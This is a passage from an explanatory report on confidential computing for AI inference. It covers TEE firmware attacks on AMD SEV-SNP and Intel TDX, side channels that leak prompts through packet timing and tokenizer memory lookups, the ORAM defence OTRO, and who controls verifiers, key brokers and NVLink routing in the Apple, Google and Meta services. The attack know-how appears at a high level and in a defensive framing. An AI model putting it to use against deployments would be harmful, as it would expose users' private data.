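where H is a one-way hash function. Version 20 therefore gets the root seed hashed 235 times, and version 10 gets it hashed 245 times. Version 20 can compute version 10's seed by hashing ten more times, but version 10 can't work backwards to version 20's. An attacker who breaks old firmware should thus be unable to sign as newer firmware. With the root seed, however, the attacker can compute the seed for every version and produce a report that claims to come from fully updated firmware.

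In January 2026, Shen and Qin reported the first half of their attack, which runs their own code on the AMD Secure Processor. AMD published a security brief about it in May. In April, they reported extracting the root seed. AMD replied that its expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack depends on a flaw disclosed in 2021.

That reply is not very reassuring. AMD released new firmware in 2021, but an operator can reinstall the old version, and the boot code that accepts it is permanently built into the chip. The versioned keys were supposed to reveal this to a remote verifier, but someone with the root seed can defeat them. A verifier that distrusts the operator has little choice but to reject Milan processors. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on that generation.

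Several other recent flaws let a malicious host interfere with an SEV-SNP virtual machine, most of them by changing its data or behaviour rather than reading its memory. Two of them undermine the Reverse Map Table, in which the processor records who owns each page of memory, or the hardware around it:

- RMPocalypse (2025) lets the host corrupt the table while the processor is setting it up. Cybersecurity Help's *Race condition in certain AMD processors* (2025) lists an update from AMD.
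- Fabricked (2026) changes how memory requests travel inside the processor. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* says that it affects some Zen 5 products and that AMD has released or scheduled fixes.

StackWarp (2026) corrupts the stack pointer inside the virtual machine, which a program uses to keep track of its place. Fixes are available, according to AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a host setting that can make the AMD Secure Processor read outdated data and lose the virtual machine's recent changes.

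AMD's regular vulnerability lists contain more serious entries. The February list from AMD (2026) includes a flaw that could expose a virtual machine's memory and let the host alter it. The May list from AMD (2026) includes one that could let a host administrator run code on the AMD Secure Processor. AMD is supplying firmware updates for the flaws on the May list.

The official severity scores can mislead buyers of confidential computing. AMD gives StackWarp 3.2 out of 10 under one version of the scoring system and 4.6 under another, and it gives Fabricked 5.9. The system lowers the score of a flaw that only an administrator can exploit, which is reasonable when administrators are trusted, as they usually are, but confidential computing treats the administrator as a potential attacker. Fixes also reach servers slowly, because AMD sends new firmware to the manufacturers, who then have to release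 their own updates. A customer is protected only once the operator has installed the update and the verifier rejects older versions.

Researchers have attacked Intel TDX through software too. *TDXploit* (2025), by Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, presented new ways for a host to run a virtual machine one instruction at a time and observe its use of the processor's cache. Such techniques don't decrypt memory, but they can reveal what a program is doing. Gu and colleagues reported milder weaknesses in NVIDIA's confidential mode on the H100, which exposed message headers and timing but no prompts or weights.

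### Leaks through packet sizes and timing

Encryption hides a message's content but not its length or timing. Chat services usually send an answer piece by piece as the model produces it, so anyone watching the network sees encrypted packets whose sizes and spacing depend on the text. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) showed that these patterns can reveal the topic of a conversation.

A TEE does not prevent this leak, because the observer could be the user's internet provider, which needs no access to the server. The service can pad packets to the same size, but this adds traffic and their timing will still vary. It can also send tokens in groups. If a model produces a token every 10 milliseconds and the service sends ten at a time, the first token in each group waits an extra 90 milliseconds, and the user sees the answer arrive in small bursts.

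### Prompts recovered from the tokenizer

The tokenizer, which runs on the CPU, leaks more because it looks up pieces of words in large tables. The virtual machine's memory is encrypted, but a malicious host can still find out which parts of it the program uses. Each table entry stays at the same address while the server runs, so the sequence of lookups reflects the words of the prompt.

In *OTRO*, Lee and colleagues describe an earlier attack, TDXRay, that recovered prompts from an unmodified TDX virtual machine this way. The reconstructed text was more than 90 percent similar to the original across several families of models. The attacker needed control of the host's software but did not need an interposer or a stolen key. For a hospital worried about a cloud company reading patient records, this attack is a more direct threat than most of the firmware flaws.

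The standard defence is oblivious RAM (ORAM), which moves data around and adds decoy accesses so that the addresses reveal nothing about what the program is looking up. Existing versions are slow. Lee and colleagues tested several defences with the tokenizer of Llama 3.1:

| Defence | Time to tokenize, compared with no protection |
|---|---|
| Tree-based ORAM | 19.3 times |
| Square-root ORAM | 114.1 times |
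| Square-root ORAM, not counting reshuffles | 3.6 times |
| Running the tokenizer on the GPU | 631.7 times |

With tree-based ORAM, users waited 3.1 times as long on average for an answer to begin, and up to 5.1 times as long with Gemma-3-4B. Square-root ORAM is fast until it has to reshuffle the entire table after a fixed number of lookups.

OTRO avoids most of that wait by keeping several copies of the tokenizer's tables, each in a different secret order, and reshuffling a used copy while the others serve lookups. This works because the tokenizer never changes the tables. OTRO also splits long prompts into chunks so that the CPU can tokenize one chunk while the GPU processes the previous one.

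Lee and colleagues report that, on a TDX virtual machine with an H100, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B took no longer to produce a first token from long prompts than they did without protection. They don't make the same claim for Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model they tested. The defence also uses memory and CPU time, because a model with a long context window may need tens of copies and enough processor threads to reshuffle them all at once.

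OTRO protects the lookups for both the prompt and the answer, but it does not hide all other signs of the tokenizer's activity. An attacker who could observe how the processor predicts a program's next step might still learn something from the tokenizer's comparisons. The host can also see the prompt's length unless the service pads requests to standard sizes.

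## Who operates the keys, the verifiers and the management software?

Unlike the attackers in the previous section, a company that runs part of the attestation system doesn't have to defeat the hardware. It can sign a false statement that a machine passed if it runs the verifier, or hand out the key to the model weights if it runs the key broker. An employee or intruder with the right access could do the same, and a government could order the company to do it.

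| Function | Usual operator | What that operator could do | Would the customer notice? | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip certificates and revocation | Intel, AMD, NVIDIA | Certify a fake chip, or leave a stolen key valid | Probably not | None for the certificates; a list of permitted machines limits the damage |
| Reference values for firmware | The same companies | Approve malicious firmware | Only that a new value has appeared | An own list of older, accepted values |
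| Verifier | NVIDIA, Intel, Microsoft, Google | Pass a machine that should fail | Only by checking the evidence again | A local verifier |
| Firmware and helper layers in the virtual machine | Cloud company | Read memory from inside the TEE | Only by tying each hash to known code | Firmware that the customer builds |
| Key broker | Cloud company, model owner or a third party | Copy the key, or send it to the wrong machine | No | An own broker, or a key split among several |
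| Launch, routing and updates | Cloud company or service provider | Stop the service, steer a user to a chosen machine, install new code | Stoppages yes, steering no, new code if the policy lists exact hashes | A client that picks the machine and checks each release |
| Client program | Service provider | Skip the check for one user | Rarely | A client from somebody else |

### Certificates and firmware lists from the chip makers

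Intel, AMD and NVIDIA each certify their own chips. No one else can do this, because only the maker knows which keys belong to real chips. NVIDIA also runs a remote verifier and two services, one that distributes reference values and one that reports revoked certificates.

Revocation matters more for chips than for websites, whose certificates expire within months. In Intel's (2026) sample attestation result for two NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, the certificates expire on the last day of the year 9999. If real certificates last as long, a stolen GPU key works until NVIDIA revokes its certificate. The sample also records that each revocation response matched a nonce, which stops an operator from replaying an old response from before the certificate was revoked.

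A customer who buys the CPU and GPU from different makers must still trust both not to certify fake chips. TEE.fail showed that someone with a false CPU certificate can borrow a genuine GPU's report. Someone with a false GPU certificate could attach a fake GPU to a genuine confidential virtual machine, which would then send prompts to the fake GPU.

The makers also decide which firmware counts as good. The IETF, the internet standards body, shows on its wiki how to download one of NVIDIA's reference manifests, for a network card, with a single web request. A customer can therefore save the manifests and notice when a value changes. But most GPU firmware is closed source, so the customer can't tell whether a new value reflects a security fix or a back door.

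NVIDIA can also withdraw its approval. Its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* includes a "CERTHOLD" status for reference manifests, and a certificate hold is generally a suspension that the issuer can lift later. NVIDIA doesn't support downgrading Hopper server firmware from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. This makes it harder for an operator to bring back an old flaw, but a customer who distrusts a new release may have no supported way to return to the old one.

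### Who gives the verdict?

NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* presents the company's hosted verifier, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), as the most secure option. That is reasonable if the main danger is that customers will set up their own verifiers badly. It is less reasonable for a customer who wants to rely less on NVIDIA, because NVIDIA made the GPU and approved its firmware, and would then also decide whether the GPU passes attestation.

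A dishonest verifier can sign a passing result for a machine that failed, and a relying party that receives only the result can't tell. Keeping the original evidence and giving it to a second verifier guards against this. The chip signed that evidence, so the first verifier can't alter it without invalidating the signature.

According to Intel, its hosted verifier, Trust Authority, by default copies the GPU result from NRAS into its own signed result rather than checking the GPU independently. If NRAS is down, Intel issues no result, so an outage at NVIDIA could stop a laboratory from starting new servers even though nothing is wrong with its machines. Customers without an NVIDIA access key also have no guarantee of availability.

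A local verifier compares the attestation evidence with reference values on a machine the customer controls, so nobody else can fake the result. But Intel notes that NVIDIA's local GPU verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. A site with no internet connection would have to import copies of both and wouldn't learn promptly that a key had been revoked.

Open-source software can also depend on NVIDIA for its verdict on the GPU. Trustee, an open-source verifier and key broker, can run on a customer's own machines. Red Hat sells a supported version, though its support for confidential containers on NVIDIA GPUs is still a preview. But NVIDIA has customers configure Trustee to send GPU evidence to NRAS, which NVIDIA runs. Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing* announces a library that collects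 evidence from GPUs and switches and also gets its verdict from NRAS.

Microsoft and Google run verifiers for confidential machines in their own clouds. This is convenient, but it means the cloud company is checking its own machines. Its verifier can protect a customer from a single dishonest administrator who has no control over the verifier, but not from the company itself.

### Code that the cloud adds to the virtual machine

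A virtual machine needs firmware to start, and the cloud company often supplies it. Some clouds also add other software, such as the paravisor commonly found in confidential virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure. The paravisor runs beneath the customer's operating system with higher privileges. It lets ordinary operating systems run with few changes and provides a virtual version of the security chip that computers use to record what they have loaded.

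The paravisor is inside the TEE, so the hardware doesn't protect the customer from it. A malicious version could read every prompt in the virtual machine's memory. It could also falsify the measurements of the customer's software, because its virtual security chip signs them.

The CPU's launch measurement covers these layers, so a malicious version would have a different hash. But cloud providers update their firmware regularly, and a customer who accepts any version the provider has signed would also accept a malicious one that the provider had signed. Microsoft has published the source code of its paravisor, so outsiders can review it, but customers still need to match the published code to the hash.

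Some customers can choose the firmware themselves. NVIDIA's reference design for confidential containers combines OVMF, an open-source firmware for virtual machines, with a stripped-down operating system and NVIDIA's own start-up program. Using the design unchanged means relying less on the cloud company and more on NVIDIA. A customer who builds the image from source relies less on both, but has to maintain it.

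### The key broker

Confidential AI describes a design in which the laboratory gives the key to the weights and a release policy to a broker, which runs in its own confidential virtual machine.

Whoever controls an ordinary broker can copy the key or add another measurement to the policy. The laboratory might find the altered policy, but it probably wouldn't notice a copied key, since the thief can decrypt the weights anywhere. Running the broker in a TEE keeps its operator from reading the key, but the laboratory then needs a verifier to attest the broker before giving it the key. If the cloud company runs this verifier too, the laboratory still relies on that company to protect the key. At least one check has to happen on a machine the laboratory already trusts.

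The right to edit the policy is almost as sensitive as the key. Confidential AI explains that with ordinary key management, an infrastructure team may manage the network rules, an application team the rules for each key, and a security team the audit logs. The paper's system can combine these in one policy, which is simpler, but one person with permission to edit it could do more damage unless a second person has to approve each change.

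### Launch, routing, updates and the client

NVIDIA acknowledges that an infrastructure operator can refuse to start a workload or shut it down. The customer notices this at once and can move to another cloud.

A load balancer decides which server handles each request, and whoever controls it could steer all of the hospital's requests to one server with an interposer on its memory. Steering is harder to notice because the server is genuine and runs the approved software, so attestation passes. It lets the operator read one customer's prompts by tapping one machine instead of thousands, which weakens the argument that physical attacks don't scale. A service can reduce this risk by letting the client pick a server at random, or by hiding the user's identity from the load balancer.

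Updates are visible to customers whose policy lists exact hashes, but each update stops the service until somebody approves the new hash. Customers will therefore be tempted to accept anything the provider signs, which would let the provider replace the code without asking them.

The client program matters just as much, because it decides whether to send the prompt. If the client is a web page, the provider delivers its code again at every visit. The provider could send one hospital employee a version that shows a padlock without checking anything. An installed app is somewhat safer, since many users get the same file and researchers can examine it. It would be safer still for the hospital to route its traffic through a small program on its own network that performs the check. That program should come from someone other than the provider.

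### Who controls the switches?

A model split across several GPUs depends on further management software. On a B300 server, the host runs Fabric Manager and NVLSM, which control the NVSwitch chips and program them before the tenant's virtual machine starts. Yin and Wang found that the tenant can verify the virtual machine and each GPU's report and confidential mode, and can see the health and layout of the NVLink connections from inside the virtual machine. The tenant can't verify which version of Fabric Manager the host runs, how the operator configured it, or the routing tables that determine where NVLink traffic can go.

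If the operator changes those tables to send traffic between the laboratory's two GPUs to a third one, the third GPU receives ciphertext on Blackwell and should have no key for it. NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support* therefore places Blackwell's switches outside the trusted computing base, which means prompts and weights should stay secret even if the host controls every switch.

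The security of the links between GPUs depends on the GPUs agreeing on keys that the host can't interfere with. The links must also reject altered and replayed messages, since encryption alone wouldn't stop the operator from corrupting a result. Yin and Wang saw that link encryption was active, but didn't test these properties.

The operator can still cut or slow the links. Yin and Wang encountered an accidental version of this when outdated partition records on the host caused errors inside a virtual machine. The operator may also be able to count how much data each GPU sends to each of the others. Under tensor parallelism, this would reveal little more than the amount of text. Under expert parallelism, the traffic depends on which experts process each token, so it might reveal something about the content, though this attack has not been demonstrated.

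Hopper's switches carry plaintext, but the tenant can at least check them, because NVIDIA's attestation covers their configuration.

#### Has NVIDIA closed the gap?

There is no public sign that it has done so on B300 servers. Intel's sample result, from a page dated June 2026, has fields for each GPU's driver, firmware and certificates, but none for Fabric Manager or the routing tables. In its rack systems, NVIDIA attests the switches' firmware and the software that starts their operating system. This could expose altered firmware, but not a malicious routing table on a genuine switch, because the table is data that software loads later. On its product page for the Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA doesn't explain how a tenant would verify the routing.

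Renting a whole server may avoid the problem. According to Ubicloud, a cloud company, an ordinary, non-confidential virtual machine with all eight GPUs of a B200 server can also control the switches and run Fabric Manager. If the same setup works in confidential mode, the tenant could include Fabric Manager in its measured software. NVIDIA already requires confidential containers to take all the GPUs and switches on a server. Under Confidential Bare Metal, the tenant also runs the host.

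Tenants who share a server need a different solution. Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that can produce attestation evidence, and signing the routing state. Moving Fabric Manager may not require a very different design. OpenNebula, which makes cloud management software, already runs it in a small service virtual machine on each host, though its description doesn't mention attestation. Signing the routing state is necessary because a genuine Fabric Manager could still load a malicious configuration.

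### What a government could order

In 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get past the passcode on one iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after it got into the phone another way. A similar order could require NVIDIA to certify a fake GPU, a verifier's operator to pass one particular machine, or a service provider to send a modified client to one user. Whether the law permits this depends on the country. An order may also forbid the company from telling anyone about it.

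The key broker is probably the easiest target for a government order, because its operator only has to hand over a key that already exists. Confidential computing does help a cloud company that has only ciphertext, because it can truthfully answer an order for a customer's prompts by saying that it can't read them. The government might then order the company to open the server and attach an interposer, which takes more effort and involves more people.

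Dividing the functions among companies helps less if one government can give orders to all of them. Intel, AMD, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google are all based in the United States, so a European hospital that switches from Microsoft's verifier to Intel's still depends on an American company. If the hospital runs the verifier and key broker in its own country, an order concerning them has to go through that country's courts, but American companies still control the chip certificates.

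### Three ways to run the same service

Suppose the laboratory serves its model from a rented cloud server and the hospital sends patient records to it. The companies could divide the work in several ways:

| Arrangement | What the cloud company could still do | What the laboratory could still do | Who must be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud runs everything | Take the weights' key, or approve firmware that reads prompts | Approve code that copies prompts | The cloud company, the laboratory and the chip makers |
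| The customers run the verifiers and key broker | Attack the hardware, or stop the service | Approve code that copies prompts, if the hospital accepts its hashes | The laboratory and the chip makers, and the cloud company's guards |
| Several parties approve each release | Attack the hardware, or stop the service | Nothing, unless enough approvers miss it or agree to it | Enough of the approvers and the chip makers, and the cloud company's guards |

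If the cloud company runs everything, confidential computing still protects against other tenants and against administrators who can't change the verifier, firmware or key service. Many customers would consider this a worthwhile improvement. But the laboratory has only the company's promises to protect its weights from the company itself.

In the second arrangement, the laboratory runs the key broker and its verifier, and the hospital runs a verifier for its own client. The cloud company can no longer give itself the key to the weights. If its machines require a paravisor, however, the customers must either inspect that code or keep trusting the company. The hospital's verifier also needs hashes to compare against. If the hospital copies them from the laboratory, it still relies on the laboratory's judgement about which software to accept, even though it runs the check itself.

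The third arrangement deals with that judgement. The client and the key broker accept a release only if enough independent parties have signed its measurement. These could be the laboratory, an auditor chosen by the hospital and a university. Suppose each of the three has a 10 percent chance of approving a malicious release, and they make their mistakes independently. If any two signatures are enough, the release gets through with a probability of

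3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent

If all three must sign, this falls to 0.1 percent, but urgent repairs become harder. If each party also has a 10 percent chance of being unavailable when a patch is urgent, the chance of a delay is 2.8 percent under the two-signature rule and 27 percent when all three must sign.

Real approvers won't be fully independent. They may rely on the same review or answer to the same government, and then the true risk is closer to that of a single approver. The rule also has to cover changes to the client and the broker, because anyone who can update those programs without anyone else's approval can remove the rule.

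The approvers could protect the weights' key in a similar way. Each would run a broker that holds one share of the key, and any two shares would be enough to rebuild it. Each broker would check the server before releasing its share. Because one share isn't enough, a single dishonest or compelled broker couldn't leak the key. The complete key would still exist inside the server, where a physical attacker could look for it.

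### If one company does it all

If the laboratory writes the server's code, approves the measurements, runs the verifier and ships the client, it can copy the hospital's records without forging anything or causing a check to fail. It adds a copying function to the server, puts the new hash on its list of approved measurements and installs the release. The chip then reports the hash correctly, the verifier finds it on the list and the client sends the records.

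Attestation therefore adds very little protection against the laboratory in this case. It still protects the hospital from the cloud company and from laboratory employees who can log in to servers but can't approve a release.

Defenders of such services reply that public logs and outside inspection make cheating detectable even where they can't prevent it. If the client accepts only logged releases, the laboratory has to publish the hash of its copying program in a permanent, public entry that it then has to explain. This is a real improvement over an ordinary cloud service, where the laboratory could change the code for an afternoon and leave no trace outside its own systems.

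But the reply holds only if the laboratory can't secretly replace the client for one customer. A modified client could skip checking the log, and the log would show nothing wrong. Outsiders must also compare copies of the log, match each hash to source code and read that code, and the measurement must cover configuration files as well as programs.

Even when all of this works, the risk of detection deters a company only if being caught would hurt it. A large provider that depends on customers' trust has much more to lose than a company close to bankruptcy, and a signed log entry would be strong evidence against it in court. A company under a secret legal order can't install a special version without publishing the hash, which gives it an argument for resisting the order, although the government could ask for a modified client instead. Software logs don't protect against a chip maker, because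 a fake chip can report the hash of a legitimate release.

Detection also comes too late for records that have already leaked. If reviewers take seven days to find the copying function and the hospital sends 1,000 records a day, the laboratory gets 7,000 of them. The hospital could avoid this by having its client accept only releases that have been in the log for at least seven days without an objection from a reviewer the hospital trusts. A malicious release that reviewers caught within the week would never receive a record. The laboratory would have to keep the previous version running in the meantime, and the hospital would get security fixes a week late unless its reviewers could approve urgent ones sooner.

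## How do services in use divide the trust?

Apple, Google and Meta each run a confidential service that answers requests from phones, and each writes both the server's code and the program on the phone that checks the server. Microsoft rents out protected machines and leaves customers to run their own services on them. Phala publishes dstack, its software for confidential applications.

| | Apple: Private Cloud Compute | Google: Private AI Compute | Meta: Private Processing | Microsoft: Azure confidential GPU machines | Phala: dstack |
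|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Deployed in 2024; on Google Cloud, in preview from June 2026 | Deployed in 2025; lasting memory planned | Deployed in 2025 | On sale | On sale |
| Hardware that holds the plaintext | Apple chips; on Google Cloud, Intel CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs | AMD CPUs and Google's own TPUs | AMD CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs | AMD CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs | Intel CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs |
| Who writes the code | Apple; on Google Cloud, Apple and Google share the host software | Google | Meta | The customer, on top of Microsoft's paravisor | The application's developer, on top of dstack |
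| Who approves a version | Apple | Google | Meta | The customer, and Microsoft for its own layer | The developer |
| Who can inspect it | Anyone can examine the binaries | Auditors see source code; the public sees hashes | Auditors see source code; outsiders see a public log | The customer; Microsoft has published the paravisor's source | Anyone can read dstack's source |
| What the client checks | That Apple approved the server's software | In 2025, that the server could use a known key | An attestation report for each connection | Whatever the customer programs | CPU and GPU reports |
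| How identity is separated from the request | Outside relay and anonymous credentials | Outside relays and anonymous tokens | Outside relay and anonymous credentials | Left to the customer | Left to the developer |
| What outsiders found | Ernst & Young examined the controls on server provisioning | Strong protection from insiders, but not from Google as a whole | 28 issues, eight of high severity | Depends on the customer's application | Applications passed attestation with no TEE protection |

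### Apple's first design

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests too demanding for the model on an iPhone. Apple set five requirements for the system. Servers must keep nothing from a request after answering it, technical measures rather than policies must enforce the promises, and administrators must have no special access to a running server. An attacker must not be able to single out one user without attacking the whole system. Outsiders must be able to check that the servers run the software Apple published.

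The phone encrypts each request for particular servers only after checking that their attested software matches an entry in Apple's public log. It sends the request through a relay run by another company, along with a credential that proves the user may use the service without identifying them. The relay receives the phone's address but can't read the request, and it doesn't pass the address on to the server that decrypts it.

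This left Apple in charge of nearly everything else. It designed the chips, ran the data centres, wrote the server software and approved each version of it. It also wrote the phone's operating system, which checked the servers. Users did not have to trust a separate cloud company or GPU maker, but their only protection from Apple was the chance that somebody would catch it cheating.

Apple therefore put a lot of effort into letting outsiders inspect the system. In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple gave everyone access to a virtual research environment that auditors and selected researchers had used first. Trail of Bits wrote *PCC* (2024) days after the original announcement, based only on Apple's own description. It called the design a bold step forward but warned that the fine print concealed some of its risks.

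In Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), the accounting firm Ernst & Young examines management's statement that controls over the PCC provisioning system were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. The examination is useful evidence about how Apple sets up its servers, but it does not replace a review of the code. The period it covers also ended before Apple announced that PCC would run on another company's machines.

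### Apple on Google's machines

Apple made that announcement on 8 June 2026. Its newest models use technology from Google's Gemini family, and the most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and using tools on the user's behalf, now runs on NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud. HotHardware's *Apple Taps NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs In Google Cloud To Power Next-Gen Siri* calls the model on those GPUs AFM 3 Cloud Pro. Apple also continues to run PCC on its own chips.

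According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the five requirements have not changed, but the hardware behind them has. Intel TDX protects the virtual machine, NVIDIA's confidential mode protects the GPU, and Google's Titan security chip helps establish that the server started correctly. These protections mostly guard different things, so InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) makes the arrangement sound safer than it is by describing them as three stacked layers of trust. An attacker who can read the virtual machine's memory gets the prompt on its way to the GPU, however well NVIDIA protects the GPU.

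Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone. Confidential computing normally treats the host's software as hostile and leaves it out of the trusted computing base. Apple's most unusual addition is to put that software back in, along with the firmware. Both follow the same rules as the rest of Private Cloud Compute, so outsiders can inspect them and nobody gets privileged access. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) report in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built an open-source host stack for this purpose.

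A larger trusted computing base usually means more can go wrong, but there is a good reason for it here. The TDXRay attack recovered prompts without breaking any encryption, by using the host's software to watch the tokenizer's memory accesses. If the host can run only software that outsiders have inspected, a rogue administrator can't install the spying program. This assurance still depends on the company that runs the data center, because it also makes Titan, which Patil and Lagar-Cavilla say helps to ensure the integrity of the boot process.

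Apple also requires two separate roots of trust, from independent vendors, for any component that could leak user data if compromised. This should defeat an attacker who has stolen only an Intel attestation key, because the forged report would lack the second vendor's confirmation. Apple doesn't say which vendors vouch for which component. If Google's Titan chip is one of the two roots, the requirement protects users less against Google than against outsiders, because Google would need to defeat only the other root.

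The third addition is an append-only ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. Apple presents it as a defence against supply-chain attacks, in which someone installs a tampered component in a machine before it goes into service. The ledger could also help to exclude a genuine Intel server that is in an attacker's possession and isn't part of the fleet. But it can't show whether somebody later opened one of the listed machines.

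Other measures limit the damage from bugs. A separate process reads each request's network data first, so a malicious request that takes over this process has not yet reached the rest of the system. Apple restarts shared inference software after a short time, which cuts off an intruder who got further. The attested keys are in another confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input. Attestation can't protect users from a flaw in approved software, so these precautions matter on any hardware.

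Apple keeps control of the software. Google can't give phones its own version, because Apple devices trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved. But Apple could approve a release that copies prompts, and NVIDIA could certify a fake GPU, so NVIDIA's claim that no one, "not even the system's builders", can look at users' data is too strong. The design makes some of these abuses risky to attempt, since Apple promises to publish every binary.

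#### Who can now betray the user?

The first design required users to trust Apple. In the second, they must still trust Apple to approve only safe code, but they must also trust Google to keep attackers, including any on its own staff, away from the hardware, and Intel and NVIDIA to protect the keys that authenticate their chips. More companies can now cause a failure, although each of the others controls a smaller part of the system than Apple does.

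Running PCC on Google's machines does little for users who worry mainly about Apple, because Apple never needed physical access to approve bad software. Users who worry mainly about Google are worse off. Google previously had no part in running PCC, and now only technical barriers and its agreement with Apple keep it from the prompts. Those barriers look stronger than in an ordinary confidential cloud service, but Google has the machines, and Intel excludes physical attacks on its memory encryption from its threat model.

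flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a critical blog post, objects that Apple's Secure Enclave, the security processor in its own chips, plays no part on the Google servers. It also complains that outsiders can't reproduce Apple's builds, so they can't confirm that published source code is what the servers run. The second complaint matters less than it seems for software that Apple publishes as binaries. A researcher can hash a published binary and compare it with the attested one without rebuilding anything, though finding a hidden copying function in a binary takes far longer than finding it in source code. For the open-source host stack, reproducible builds would matter a great deal.

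The protections also arrived in stages. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported at the time of the announcement that Apple had not fully implemented them, and Apple spoke of "gradually ramping" towards the complete set during the summer preview. Apple also promised researchers access to live servers in a special mode, and an updated security guide later in the year.

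### Google's central gatekeeper

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 and runs both the machines and the service. A request goes from the phone to a front-end server, then to a server that chooses where to run the model. Both servers use AMD processors with SEV-SNP. The model runs on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Another protected server checks the answer against Google's policies before sending it back to the phone. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the TPU platform's protections as "comparable to a typical TEE" and says that nobody but the user, not even Google, can access the data.

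The outside auditors were more guarded. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 100 person-days of work that Google commissioned from the security company NCC Group. The most revealing part is its account of what the phone checks.

The phone's software contains a public key, and a Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key. The front-end server needs a token from Borg Prime, the central system that manages tasks across Google's network, before Keystore will decrypt anything for it. Borg Prime is supposed to issue the token only after checking the server's attestation report. The phone can therefore confirm that the server can use the right key, but the user has to trust Google to have checked the report.

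Google is the verifier, the key broker and the author of the policy. Anderson and colleagues point out that it could therefore have Borg Prime issue a fraudulent token to a modified front-end server that copies the data elsewhere. They conclude that users get a high level of protection from malicious insiders, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose their data.

They also consider this unavoidable, because Google designs the TPUs and could always build in a backdoor that leaks data. That is true of the chips, but it is a weak defence of the central gatekeeper, because adding a backdoor to a chip means redesigning hardware, whereas issuing a fraudulent token means changing software that Google already runs. A government that wanted one person's prompts would find it much easier to demand the token.

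Google has since promised to narrow this gap. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google has revised its technical brief, released the results of an independent audit, and opened a public, tamper-proof record of the software on its servers. Devices will be able to check that this software is genuine and unmodified before they send personal data. Google already published hashes of its server programs in 2025, but it left outside inspection of the attestation evidence to a future release. If phones reject any server whose software is not in the public record, a fraudulent token will no longer be enough.

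In the same announcement, Google said it plans to give the service a memory that lasts across sessions and devices. The service used to erase everything at the end of a task. The stored data will be encrypted, with the keys only on users' devices, and a protected server will decrypt it briefly to answer a request and then encrypt it again. This protects the data in storage, but an attacker who compromises the server while it is working could get months of personal history instead of a single question.

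#### Hiding who asked

Google separates users from their requests with two mechanisms. Cloudflare and Fastly run relays that hide the phone's network address, and blind signatures let the phone prove it is entitled to use the service without identifying itself.

For a blind signature, the phone picks a token m and a random number r. It multiplies m by r^e, where e is part of Google's public signing key, and sends the result along with its device certificate. Google's issuing server checks the certificate and signs by raising the number to its private exponent d. Leaving out the padding, and working with remainders modulo a large number N, this gives

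(m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r

The phone divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on a token that the issuing server has never seen. When the phone later shows the token to the relay, nobody can match it to the earlier request, even if the issuing and inference servers share their records. If Google issued a fraudulent token, this unlinkability would be the only remaining defence against targeting one user. It doesn't help if the prompt itself identifies its author, as a patient record would.

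Anderson and colleagues found that an attacker might still identify a user from traffic timing under particular conditions. They rated this hard to exploit, and Google replied that the traffic of many simultaneous users hides each individual user. Messages also had no padding, so an observer could tell how long each prompt and answer was.

Two smaller findings show how ordinary code can weaken the design. In the library that sets up protected connections, the function that ties the attestation to the connection reported success even when no attestation had succeeded. Other code should prevent that situation, but the auditors recommended that the function fail instead. The auditors also had to watch by screen share as Google employees crashed three programs to show that none saved its memory to disk. The crash tool still displayed the programs' error messages, which might have contained user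 data. Google says its software removes everything except fixed text from these messages, though it can't rule out bugs in that step.

### Meta lets the phone check

Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages. For each connection, the WhatsApp app on the user's phone receives a fresh attestation report and checks it, whereas Google's 2025 design did this check on Google's servers. To get around the check, Meta would have to publicly approve a bad release or change the app, because a fraudulent token from an internal service wouldn't be enough.

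Many of the problems that auditors found before launch were in that check. The app accepted old reports, trusted the patch level that the firmware reported, and did not verify whose AMD processor had signed the reports. NCC Group's review of Google's Private AI Compute found fewer alarming flaws, but that does not show that Google's service was safer. The review excluded the AMD-based computing platform and the phone apps, where two of these three problems would have been if Google had made the same mistakes. The third, accepting old reports, hardly arises for Google because the phone receives no report to check.

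Like Google, Meta still runs the machines, writes the server code and supplies the app. Apple's arrangement with Google Cloud is the only one of these three consumer services in which one company approves the software and another holds the hardware.

### Renting the machine instead

With Azure's confidential GPU machines, the division of trust depends mostly on the customer. The laboratory from the earlier examples could rent one, install its own model server and run its own verifier and key broker. It would need to trust Microsoft for the paravisor and for physical security, but not to approve its code. A hospital that used the laboratory's service would get whatever checks the laboratory chose to offer. Microsoft adds no relay or anonymous credential, so the laboratory would also be responsible for hiding who sent a request.

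Google Cloud offers building blocks, example code and a tutorial for the same kind of service. A client app encrypts each prompt so that only the inference server in the TEE can decrypt it, and the answer returns over the same encrypted channel. Building a service this way takes far less work than building PCC, but it leaves out most of what Apple added, such as the inspected host software and the ledger of machines.

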